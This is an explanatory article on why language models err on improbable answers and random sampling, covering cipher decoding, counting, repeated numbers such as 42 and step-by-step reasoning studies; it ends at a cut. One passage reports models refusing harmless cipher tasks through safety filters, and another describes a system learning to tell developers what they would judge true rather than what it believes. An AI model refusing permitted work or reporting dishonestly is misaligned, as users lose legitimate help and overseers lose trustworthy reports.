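# Human-like failures of language models on random and low-probability sequences

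## What the failures are and what they might show

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that continue a piece of text. They fail at some tasks that a few lines of ordinary code would get right every time. Researchers have paid particular attention to two kinds of failure, partly because people fail in similar ways. A model that has to write out an unusual sentence tends to write a more common one instead. When it has to produce something random, such as a coin flip or a number, it tends to produce some results more often than others.

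Ciphers show clearly how a model slips into more usual wording. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13, the common one online, moves each letter thirteen places, so a second shift of thirteen restores the message. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a preprint on how training shapes a model's errors, shows OpenAI's GPT-4 decoding two rot-13 messages. It decoded one correctly as "First, she just posted to her Instagram story". The other read "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 returned "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". The second message is no harder to shift, but its sentence is less likely as English. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), puts GPT-4's accuracy at 51% for high-probability sentences and 13% for low-probability ones.

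In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. Other models repeat different numbers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) prints four replies from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to a similar request, all of them 53.

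Newer models still do this. On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six systems for six numbers between 1 and 49, using four wordings. One system, gpt-5.6-luna, gave the same six numbers in 101 of 200 answers. There are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so the chance of any repeat in 200 fair draws is about one in 700. Żatuchin did not check whether the providers' servers were reusing stored answers, which would inflate the number of repeats.

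### Predicting text and drawing text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

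Next-token prediction is the task of making such forecasts well, and it takes up most of a model's training. At each position in a passage, the training program compares the forecast with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's parameters so that this token would get a higher probability another time. The measure of error is the loss, the average of minus the log probability of the actual next token:

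loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

Here T is the number of positions, and the sum runs over all of them. If "all" comes next in the textbook example, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If "that" comes next, it is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A forecast that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Over a large body of text, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, even when those frequencies reflect human quirks. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people, asked for a number between 0 and 9, chose 7. Suppose a text recorded those answers and, for simplicity, the other nine digits shared the rest evenly. A model that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have an average loss of 2.30. Matching the actual frequencies would lower the loss to 2.17, because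 the uneven forecast better predicts what people write.

To write text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature changes the odds before each draw. The model first computes a raw score u for each token. The software divides every score by the temperature τ, takes exponentials and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

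p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for their four words:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, while raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the tokens. A strong bias towards one token can therefore persist at high temperatures. A token that scores 5 points above its nearest rival is about 148 times as likely as that rival to be sampled at temperature 1, and still 12 times as likely at temperature 2.

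A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further steps that developers use to turn it into an instruction-tuned model. Developers first train it, with the same kind of loss, on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then show it pairs of responses that people have usually marked as accepted or rejected, and use reinforcement learning or a related method to make responses like the accepted ones more likely. GPT-4 and gpt-4o have both had this later training, so their errors could in principle come from either it or the prediction stage. McCoy and colleagues analyse only the prediction stage because it is much longer, and they conjecture that it has more influence.

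### Priors and log probabilities

A model's prior for a piece of text is the probability it assigns to that text before it uses the evidence in the task. "Annabeth" is a name people use, while "Annathon" hardly exists, so a model trained on human text will have a much higher prior for "Annabeth".

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain how this can make a model decode a cipher wrongly. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to how well the answer fits the message multiplied by the answer's prior probability. In an invented example, the prior is 1 in 10,000 for "Annabeth" and 1 in 10 million for "Annathon", the correct answer, and the model's imperfect reading of the coded letters favours "Annathon" by 100 to 1. The prior favours "Annabeth" by 1,000 to 1, so "Annabeth" comes out 10 times as probable and the model gives the wrong name.

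Researchers usually do this calculation in logarithms, so that they can add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The log probability of "Annabeth" here is −9.2 and that of "Annathon" is −16.1, a gap of 6.9. The evidence from the letters favors "Annathon" by 4.6, which is too little to close the gap. The log probability of a whole sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a sentence with many improbable tokens has a very negative total.

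The prior matters only because the model is uncertain about the letters. If the model decoded them exactly, "Annabeth" would have a fit of zero because it does not match the coded letters, and multiplying that by any prior would still give zero.

### Low probability and randomness

Odd sentences and random sequences differ in what counts as a right answer, though both look unlike ordinary text. The Annathon sentence is improbable as English, but the cipher determines every letter, so only one answer is correct. When someone asks for a random number from 1 to 100, any single answer is acceptable, including 42. The failure appears only over many requests, when the share of 42s is far from one in a hundred.

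A random process like flipping a fair coin gives every sequence of the same length the same probability. Twenty flips can come out in 1,048,576 ways, each with a log probability of −13.9, so twenty heads in a row is exactly as likely as any particular jumble of heads and tails. Many people still find the jumble more random. That impression has some basis if it is about kinds of sequences rather than individual ones, because 184,756 of the sequences have ten heads and ten tails, and only one has twenty heads.

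People who have to make up a random answer seem to be guided by how it looks. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari summarises, argued that people asked for the first number that comes to mind try to give one that looks spontaneous. A model that learns from what people write could pick up such habits. For example, a writer who invents coin flips and switches sides after 60% of them is about 2,200 times as likely to produce twenty strictly alternating flips as twenty heads. A model that had learned to predict this writer perfectly would give the two sequences the same ratio of probabilities, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

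### Four accounts

Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures, and four of them cover most of the ground.

- On the imitation account, the model has learned to produce what a human would produce, human errors included.
- On the prior account, the model predicts or solves as well as it can, and it errs because its prior came from human text.
- On the post-training account, the bias comes from instruction tuning and preference training and owes little to next-token prediction.
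- On the sampling-limit account, the model can describe the distribution that the user wants but cannot turn it into matching output probabilities, so that its answers pile up on a few values.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the cipher errors need not have the same cause as the repeated 42s. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If a bias comes from post-training, the base model should have less of it. If the prior causes the errors, they should become rarer as the model gets better at using the evidence it is given. If the model is limited in how well it can sample, it should still describe a distribution correctly even when its draws are wrong. The imitation explanation is harder to test because it is a claim about what the model has learned to aim for.

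### What training selects for and what a model learns

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, which for a base model is the prediction loss. The learned objective is whatever the finished model aims at, if it aims at anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction for machine learning in general. Its toy example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so you need a maze with blue doors and other red objects to tell which one the agent learned.

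The same paper warns against finding aims everywhere. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it is not trying to do anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A language model may not fit that description, in which case "it aims at human-like output" is at most a summary of its behaviour.

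Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training teaches a language model to predict human errors rather than make them, which is a different and often harder task. He compared the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them. One reader objected in the comments that the argument supports a claim about the training task, while the title is a claim about what the models are. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a system trained to predict could work like an actress, like a problem solver with human habits of expectation, or in some way that fits neither picture.

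Another comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls models of this kind "simulators". Janus defines the simulation objective as the best possible inference from the text so far, given the prior of the training data, which also describes the training objective. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander uses an analogy to evolution to distinguish a model's training objective from how the model works. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either.

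Watching a model during training may not reveal which objective it has learned. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that answers questions about the weather and gets feedback only on things its developers can check, such as the reported temperature. The system may learn to state what it believes or what the developers would judge to be true. These two policies give the same answers to every question the developers can check, but may differ on others, such as whether the sun was shining. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour guarantees an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct.

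Suppose a model improves until it can spread its picks evenly over 1 to 100. If it aims to give the user a random number, its favourite numbers should disappear, but if it aims to write what a person would have written, they can remain, because a person would have favourites too.

Programming offers an early example of the second pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, on prompts with and without subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts was wider. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this as "Unwanted Imitation". In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model can predict well by continuing a buggy program with more bugs. Good prediction alone would produce this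 result, whether or not Codex aimed to resemble a programmer.

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested small open code models on real one-line Java bugs and their fixes. When completing the code, the models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each version's tokens, the lowest and highest token probabilities both favoured the fix. Other measures did not agree, and one of them, the Gini coefficient, switched to favouring the bug when only the buggy version had been in the training data. Two measures out of several are weak evidence that the models had the fixed line available when they wrote the buggy one.

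## How the probability of the right answer affects accuracy

The Bayesian explanation that McCoy and colleagues gave for cipher errors in their journal article of 2024 covers other tasks too, including any with only one right answer. They treat the model's job as finding the most probable output for a given input. In decoding, the input is the prompt with the coded message, and the output is the decoded sentence. Bayes' rule gives:

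P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it does not affect their ranking. The best output is the one with the largest product P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the coded message, and the second is the candidate's prior probability.

A neural network has to estimate the likelihood from its training data, and its estimates are unlikely to be perfect. It therefore assigns some likelihood to several answers even when only one is right, and the prior helps decide between them.

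McCoy and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Embers of Autoregression* that their analysis describes the problem a model has to solve and leaves open how the model solves it. A model could therefore show the predicted pattern without representing a likelihood or a prior. They also note in the journal article that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the pattern, even if it doesn't use next-token prediction.

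### How accurate the decoding has to be

The strength of the evidence in this calculation depends on how often the model misreads a letter. Suppose a rot-13 message encodes the nonsense word "plonet" as "cybarg". The common word "planet" would be "cynarg", which differs only in the third letter. Suppose also that the prior is 1 in a billion for "plonet" and 1 in 10,000 for "planet". These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size is plausible.

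Now suppose the model misreads 1% of letters, and a misreading is equally likely to produce any of the 25 wrong letters. The five letters that the words share fit both equally well, so only the third letter matters. The probability of reading it as "o" is 0.99 if the word is "plonet" and 0.01/25, or 0.0004, if the word is "planet". The evidence therefore favours "plonet" by 0.99/0.0004, or 2,475 to 1. The prior favours "planet" by 100,000 to 1, so "planet" is still about 40 times as likely, even though the model reads 99% of letters correctly.

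| Letters misread | Evidence for "plonet" | Prior for "planet" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,475 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | "planet" by about 40 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | "planet" by about 4 to 1 |
| 0.025% | 99,975 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | about even |
| 0.001% | 2,499,975 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | "plonet" by about 25 to 1 |

The prior is the same in every row, so better decoding alone can remove the error. A model that gets "plonet" right may still expect "planet" as strongly as before, which makes it hard to infer a model's expectations from high scores.

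The example is too simple because it treats letters as independent. At a 1% error rate, if the nearest common word differed from the nonsense word in two letters, the evidence for the nonsense word would be 2,475 squared, or about 6 million to 1, making it far more probable than the common word. Yet "Annabeth" differs from "Annathon" in all of its last four letters. Independent misreadings would almost never produce that mistake, so GPT-4 was probably not decoding one letter at a time with a small chance of error at each.

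### Outputs, inputs and tasks

McCoy and colleagues expected two other probabilities to affect accuracy. One is task frequency, or how often internet text illustrates the task. People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, but they rarely use rot-2. A model will have seen few examples of rot-2, so its estimate of the likelihood will be noisier. In the "plonet" example, the model would misread more letters if the task were rarer.

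The other is input probability, the probability of the text that the user supplies. In the preprint's example, a model has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit", so it may convert "time" more reliably.

They predicted that output probability would affect accuracy in more cases than input probability. Neural networks usually handle new examples that resemble old ones, so an unusual input should cause trouble only if the model needs to have seen that particular input before. An unusual output causes trouble in those cases too, but also whenever the model is uncertain of the answer. It is almost always somewhat uncertain, because networks rarely give any answer a probability of exactly one. Task frequency should also regularly affect accuracy, since networks transfer a skill less easily to a new task than to a new example of a familiar one.

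### How the experiments worked

The 2023 preprint tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal article added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B. All five ran at temperature 0, so the software always took the most probable token.

The models attempted eleven tasks. They worked with shift ciphers, a cipher based on keyboard layout, and Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "frogs" into "ogsfray". They reversed the order of words, swapped each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, sorted lists, counted items and formed acronyms. They also multiplied three-digit numbers, applied a simple formula and gave the birthdays of public figures.

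McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to be difficult for models, because comparing error rates requires some errors. They mostly asked for the answer directly, without methods such as chain of thought that raise accuracy. This was the quickest and simplest way to prompt, and any other method would have worked as long as they used it on both sides of a comparison. They claim that some cases are harder for models than others, and a model that succeeds under better conditions does not refute this.

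For the tasks that use sentences, they built three sets of 100:

- The high-probability sentences came from the news site Global Voices. One is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- For the medium-probability set, a language model called RoBERTa replaced some of the words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length. The bridge sentence became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
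- The low-probability set has the words of the medium set in a shuffled order, with the first and last left in place: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The Annathon sentence belongs to the medium set. The low set reuses the medium set's words, so any difference in accuracy between the two sets must come from word order, not from how rare the words are.

The researchers estimated the probability of each sentence with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, so the measurements only approximate the priors of the tested models. They then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. They used these to test whether output probability had an effect after controlling for text length and, in most tasks, input probability.

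### Results for improbable answers

GPT-4's accuracy fell on all five of these tasks when the right answer was improbable, though by very different amounts:

| Task | High-probability answer | Low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles with the word before | 83% | 2% |
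| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

Word reversal is perhaps the most revealing case, because it involves no code or spelling. The model is given every word and only has to reverse their order. The acronym result is much weaker. In that task, the correct answer was always a real seven-letter word, either common, such as "STOPPED", or rare, such as "GAMELIN". GPT-3.5 showed a larger gap, with 39% accuracy for the most common words and 18% for the rarest.

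Article swapping has the widest gap, but it is harder to interpret because the input and output share nearly all their words. Improbable outputs therefore tend to have improbable inputs, and the regression could not separate their effects. To address this, McCoy and colleagues tested four versions of the task on the news sentences. When GPT-4 had to swap each article with the previous word, it scored 83% if the result was grammatical and 5% if it was not. When it had to swap each article with the next word, the scores were 62% and 57%. Both comparisons suggest that the output's probability affects accuracy, but the second shows only a small difference. Some kinds of scrambled sentence also seem to be inherently harder than others.

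Across the five models in the journal article, output probability had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in every combination of model and task except two. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it decoded no messages correctly in any set and so its accuracy could not fall further, and Claude 3 on acronyms, where it formed common and rare ones about equally well. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but output probability still affected its accuracy.

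All five models had been instruction-tuned, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of next-token prediction. Preliminary runs with two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, showed no clear trends because both scored 0% on most tasks.

### Counting to round numbers

Some possible answers in the counting task appear in text far more often than others. For example, people write "30" much more often than "29". In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 counted the letters in two lists, one with 30 letters and one with 29, and answered 30 both times.

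The full experiment covered every list length from 1 to 100, with 30 lists for each. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10. For every model except Llama 3, one of the five tested, accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text than with the number's size. This suggests that list length is not the only thing that makes counting hard. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 in absolute value for size. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66.

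Small numbers are also common, so the researchers ran a further test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that held size constant. They compared numbers that occur at least twice as often as their neighbours with the two numbers below and the two above, which average to the number itself. Both models were still much more accurate on the frequent numbers.

Accuracy can jump at 30 even if a model counts thirty things no better than twenty-nine. A model with only a rough estimate of the length and a strong prior for round numbers would output 30 for any list of about that size. It would be right when the list had 30 items and wrong otherwise, as GPT-4 was with its two lists. This is the same process as in the "plonet" example, where an imprecise reading of the input let the prior determine the output.

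### Results for improbable inputs

To test the effect of input probability, McCoy and colleagues swapped the inputs and outputs of the sentence tasks, so that models had to encode English sentences. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences in rot-13, 10% of the medium-probability ones and 11% of the low-probability ones. With 100 sentences in each set, the ten-point difference between high and low was statistically significant, though small compared with the 38-point gap in decoding. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms.

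The counting results were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis, as predicted, but GPT-4 was slightly better with emojis. With words, GPT-4 did better on common ones, as predicted, but GPT-3.5 did better on rare ones. Most of these differences were tiny.

Birthdays were the exception. GPT-4 gave the correct birth date for 99% of the people mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least often. It was right about the singer Carrie Underwood, but it gave 16 November 1960 for the cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model needs to have been trained on text that gives the date. The researchers had predicted a large effect for this kind of task.

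Rot-13 also allows a more direct comparison of inputs and outputs. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving forward 13 places is the same as moving back 13, and encoding should be exactly as hard as decoding. But encoding turns ordinary text into gibberish, and decoding does the reverse. On the news sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% for decoding and 21% for encoding, and GPT-3.5 scored 21% and 2%.

Reversing word order is also its own inverse. GPT-4 restored 97% of reversed news sentences but correctly reversed only 86% of normal ones, and for GPT-3.5 the figures were 74% and 46%. In all four comparisons, the models were more accurate when the output was ordinary text. The training data may also contain more examples of decoding than of encoding, in which case task frequency would explain part of the difference.

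### Results for rare tasks

Ciphers give the clearest evidence that task frequency matters as well. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, for mentions of each of the 25 possible shifts. The most common were rot-13, rot-1 (the simplest example) and rot-3 (which Julius Caesar used). GPT-4 decoded 82% of the news sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and at least 50% in rot-13, but only 2% in rot-2 and less than 3% in every other shift. In the journal article, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12.

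GPT-4 did worse on rot-2 than on either rot-1 or rot-3, which is hard to explain if it had learned to count along the alphabet. It seems to have learned the common ciphers separately. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, though its accuracy was still highest on rot-13.

Accuracy does not always increase with frequency. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4. Their counts also include mentions of a cipher without worked examples, so they only roughly measure how much material a model could have learned from.

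Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Put words in alphabetical order | 80% | Put words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into the same code with "-uv" for "-ay" | 13% |

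Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many worked examples of it, while the other formula has no special use. The two formulas give different answers for the same number, so GPT-4 might do better on one because its answers are more familiar. To test this, the researchers chose inputs for which both formulas gave the same set of answers. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the Celsius conversion and 0% on the other formula.

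Some of the rare tasks may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. For example, anyone who learned the alphabet forwards will probably sort more slowly in reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers offers a partial check, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so reversing an order is not always difficult for it.

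Telling the model that the formula was a temperature conversion also improved its accuracy, even on inputs above 500, which people rarely convert. The mention of temperature might have helped the model find a skill it already had, or the model might have been recalling pairs of numbers from its training data. But accuracy also rose, though by less, when the prompt opened with a sentence that added no information, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input". Some of the variation in accuracy therefore comes from the wording of the prompt, whether or not it helps identify the task.

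### Whether tokens explain the errors

One objection is that these tests are unfair to language models, because a model processes tokens rather than the individual letters that a cipher shifts. A model that hadn't learned how its tokens are spelled would fail for a reason that has little to do with probability.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9% right. Its one mistake was spelling "backend" with an "e" as the second letter. GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right, if hyphens between the letters count as correct. The journal article reports that all the models it covers passed a spelling test.

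The test used whole English words, whereas a coded message splits into stranger tokens, so tokenization may still explain some of the general difficulty of ciphers. But it poorly explains the gap between 51% and 13%, because the coded text looks like gibberish whichever sentence it encodes, and the researchers confirmed that the three sets had similar input probabilities. Tokenization also has little to do with word reversal, which doesn't require the model to use the letters within a word.

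### Tests of newer models

All these scores come from models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model makes such errors.

The closest later test with the same contrast is in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025). On 30 December 2024, Musawi and Lu gave GPT-4o shift-cipher problems made from either English or invented words and told it to write only the answer. With a shift of 3, it was right 64% of the time for English words and 10% for invented ones. With a shift of 6, the scores were 11% and 0%. These figures combine encoding and decoding, so they mix the effect of an improbable output with that of an improbable input.

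Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look in Caesar's cipher, and their encoding results support this. In a version of the test that did not restrict the format, GPT-4o still gave only the final answer when encoding. With a shift of 3, it scored 64% on English and 4% on nonsense. The correct output is gibberish in both cases, so a preference for ordinary-looking answers cannot easily explain the gap. This effect of the input is far larger than the one McCoy and colleagues found for GPT-4. They had already suggested that such effects arise when a model has memorised the coded forms of words without learning the general rule.

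The scores for individual letters fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o got the first letter of the answer right 87% of the time for English and 84% for nonsense. By the third letter, its accuracy had fallen to 65% for English and 52% for nonsense. If it were recalling whole words, English should have had a clear advantage from the first letter. A widening gap fits a prior better, because each letter already written narrows down which English word it could be. Both processes may contribute, and their effects cannot be separated in the pooled figures.

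*Base64Bench* (October 2025) tested language models on base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 characters. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 converted 73.7% of the strings perfectly, and GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, converted 65.8%. The larger models were close to perfect on common words, and none could encode the longest random strings. But those strings were at least 1,700 characters long, so their length could explain the failures just as well as their improbability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% of random strings of about 130 characters without an error, which it could hardly have done from memory.

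There is no known comparison of a 2026 model's accuracy on probable and improbable answers when it answers without reasoning. *Understanding the abilities of AI systems*, a later poster by McCoy and Zhou, takes all its results from the 2024 article. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested recent systems such as GPT-5.5 on 43 sets of tasks without chain of thought. It measures how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, not whether an improbable answer makes the same task harder.

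Safety filters have made cipher tests harder to run. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off the filters too often. Invent with Python (2026), a programming blog, reported that Claude Opus 4.6's filters paused a chat about a Caesar cipher. Anthropic advises users on its help page to avoid "cipher-like content" for this reason.

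## What step-by-step reasoning changes

Most of the models in those cipher tests had to give the whole answer at once. A model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. With a shift cipher, it might decode one letter per line and then join the letters. This should make its reading of the letters more reliable, so the prior has less influence on the answer. If the model always got the steps right and copied them faithfully, it would decode a nonsense word as easily as a common one.

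*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested how close GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B come to this at temperature 0. All three showed similar trends, so most of the analysis concerns GPT-4.

### The words and the prompts

The test items were seven-letter words. Each consisted of two GPT-4 tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so that all the answers split into tokens in the same way. The researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word was after the phrase "The word is", and grouped the words by probability into five bins of 150. The most probable bin has words like "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable has nonsense like "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They encoded every word with all 25 shifts. GPT-4 had to decode 100 words from each bin, and the researchers used the other 50 to check a statistical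 model of its results.

There were four prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the cipher, gave one example and asked for the answer.
- The letter-by-letter prompt added a worked example with one line for each letter, such as "f -> s".
- The arithmetic prompt had the model turn each letter into its position in the alphabet, apply the shift to that number and turn the result back into a letter. It included a list of the positions.
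- The number prompt set the same task without any letters, so that both the coded message and the answer were sequences of numbers.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. Decoding letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%, and on the number version it was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, and its errors came from something about letters and words. One possible cause is a prior that favors common words, since a list of numbers has no common word close to the correct answer. Another is that GPT-4 doesn't know the alphabet well. It did better with the arithmetic prompt, which supplied the alphabet, than with the letter-by-letter prompt, but its accuracy still varied from shift to shift.

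### Four processes and the patterns they would leave

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four ways in which a model might decode a word. Each would produce a different pattern of scores.

| Process | What the model would do | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | Apply the exact rule every time | 100% at every shift, for every word |
| Noisy reasoning | Apply the rule, with some chance of error in each small operation | Lower when the shift takes more operations |
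| Memorisation | Recall the ciphers that were common in its training data | A spike at rot-13 |
| Reliance on the prior | Choose the most probable answer given the input | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

A model can combine several of these. GPT-4's results showed every pattern except that of symbolic reasoning.

The model's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts. A shift of 25 is easy to undo because moving one place forward gives the same letter as moving 25 places back. On this view, decoding a letter with a shift of k takes k or 26 − k operations, whichever is smaller. These operations happen inside the model, within each line it writes, and even a small error rate would add up quickly. For illustration, if each operation had a 98% chance of success, a seven-letter word would be decoded correctly 87% of the time at a shift of 1, 65%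 at a shift of 3 and 18% at a shift of 12.

For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's letters clustered around the correct shift but also around its mirror image, so a rot-20 letter might be decoded as if the shift had been 6. Such a letter can be decoded by moving back 20 places or forward 6. GPT-4 seems to have been able to use both methods, but sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction.

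Accuracy jumped at rot-13, although on this account it should be the hardest cipher because each letter is 13 places away in either direction. Rot-1 and rot-3 are also common online, but their short shifts make them easy anyway, so rot-13 is the clearest evidence of memorisation.

Even with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy depended heavily on the probability of the answer. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the words in the most probable bin and 26% of those in the least probable.

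To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether each answer was correct. It had five predictors:

- the log probability of the coded input
- the log probability of the correct output
- how often the shift appears in the web collection C4
- the shift itself, k
- the smaller of k and 26 − k

All of these except the input's log probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). With 12,500 answers, even a modest effect could produce a p-value that small, so the gap between 26% and 70% is a better guide to how much the prior mattered.

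### When the answer departs from the steps

Written steps also let readers see where an error occurs. Suppose a model decodes four letters as S, T, A and Z. These letters spell "STAZ", but the model might write "STAY" as its answer because it is a word. That change would introduce an error if the Z was correct, or fix one if the letter should have been Y.

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answers for two shifts, using the most and least probable bins. The counts are per 100 words:

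| Cipher and words | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 decoded individual letters about equally well for common words and nonsense strings. It wrote every letter correctly for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings in rot-4, and for 16 of each in rot-13. But its final answers in rot-4 were right for 53 common words and only 8 nonsense strings. Nearly all of this gap therefore arose at the end, when GPT-4 put the letters together. It gave the wrong final answer for 14 of the 21 nonsense strings whose letters it had decoded correctly, and it corrected 34 of the 74 common words whose letters it had decoded wrongly. Such frequent corrections may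 not be typical of other shifts, because the final answers were generally less accurate than the letters across all shifts.

A preference for real words cannot explain the 19 nonsense strings that GPT-4 rescued in rot-13. The researchers suggest that in rot-13 it could either use the letters it had just written or decode the text directly from memory, while in rot-4 it could use only the letters. It rescued one nonsense string in rot-4.

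The letters helped only when GPT-4 wrote them out. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the level of the plain prompt. Errors in the worked example made little difference, so the example seems mainly to have shown GPT-4 what format to use.

GPT-4o behaved similarly at the end of 2024. When Musawi and Lu left the format of the answer open, it listed the letter mappings before decoding. The gap between English and invented words remained wide:

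| Shift | English words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Each score comes from only 25 texts. Memory of coded English words might explain the first row but is a poor explanation of the others, because GPT-4o got little right at those shifts when it had to answer without reasoning step by step.

### A model trained to reason

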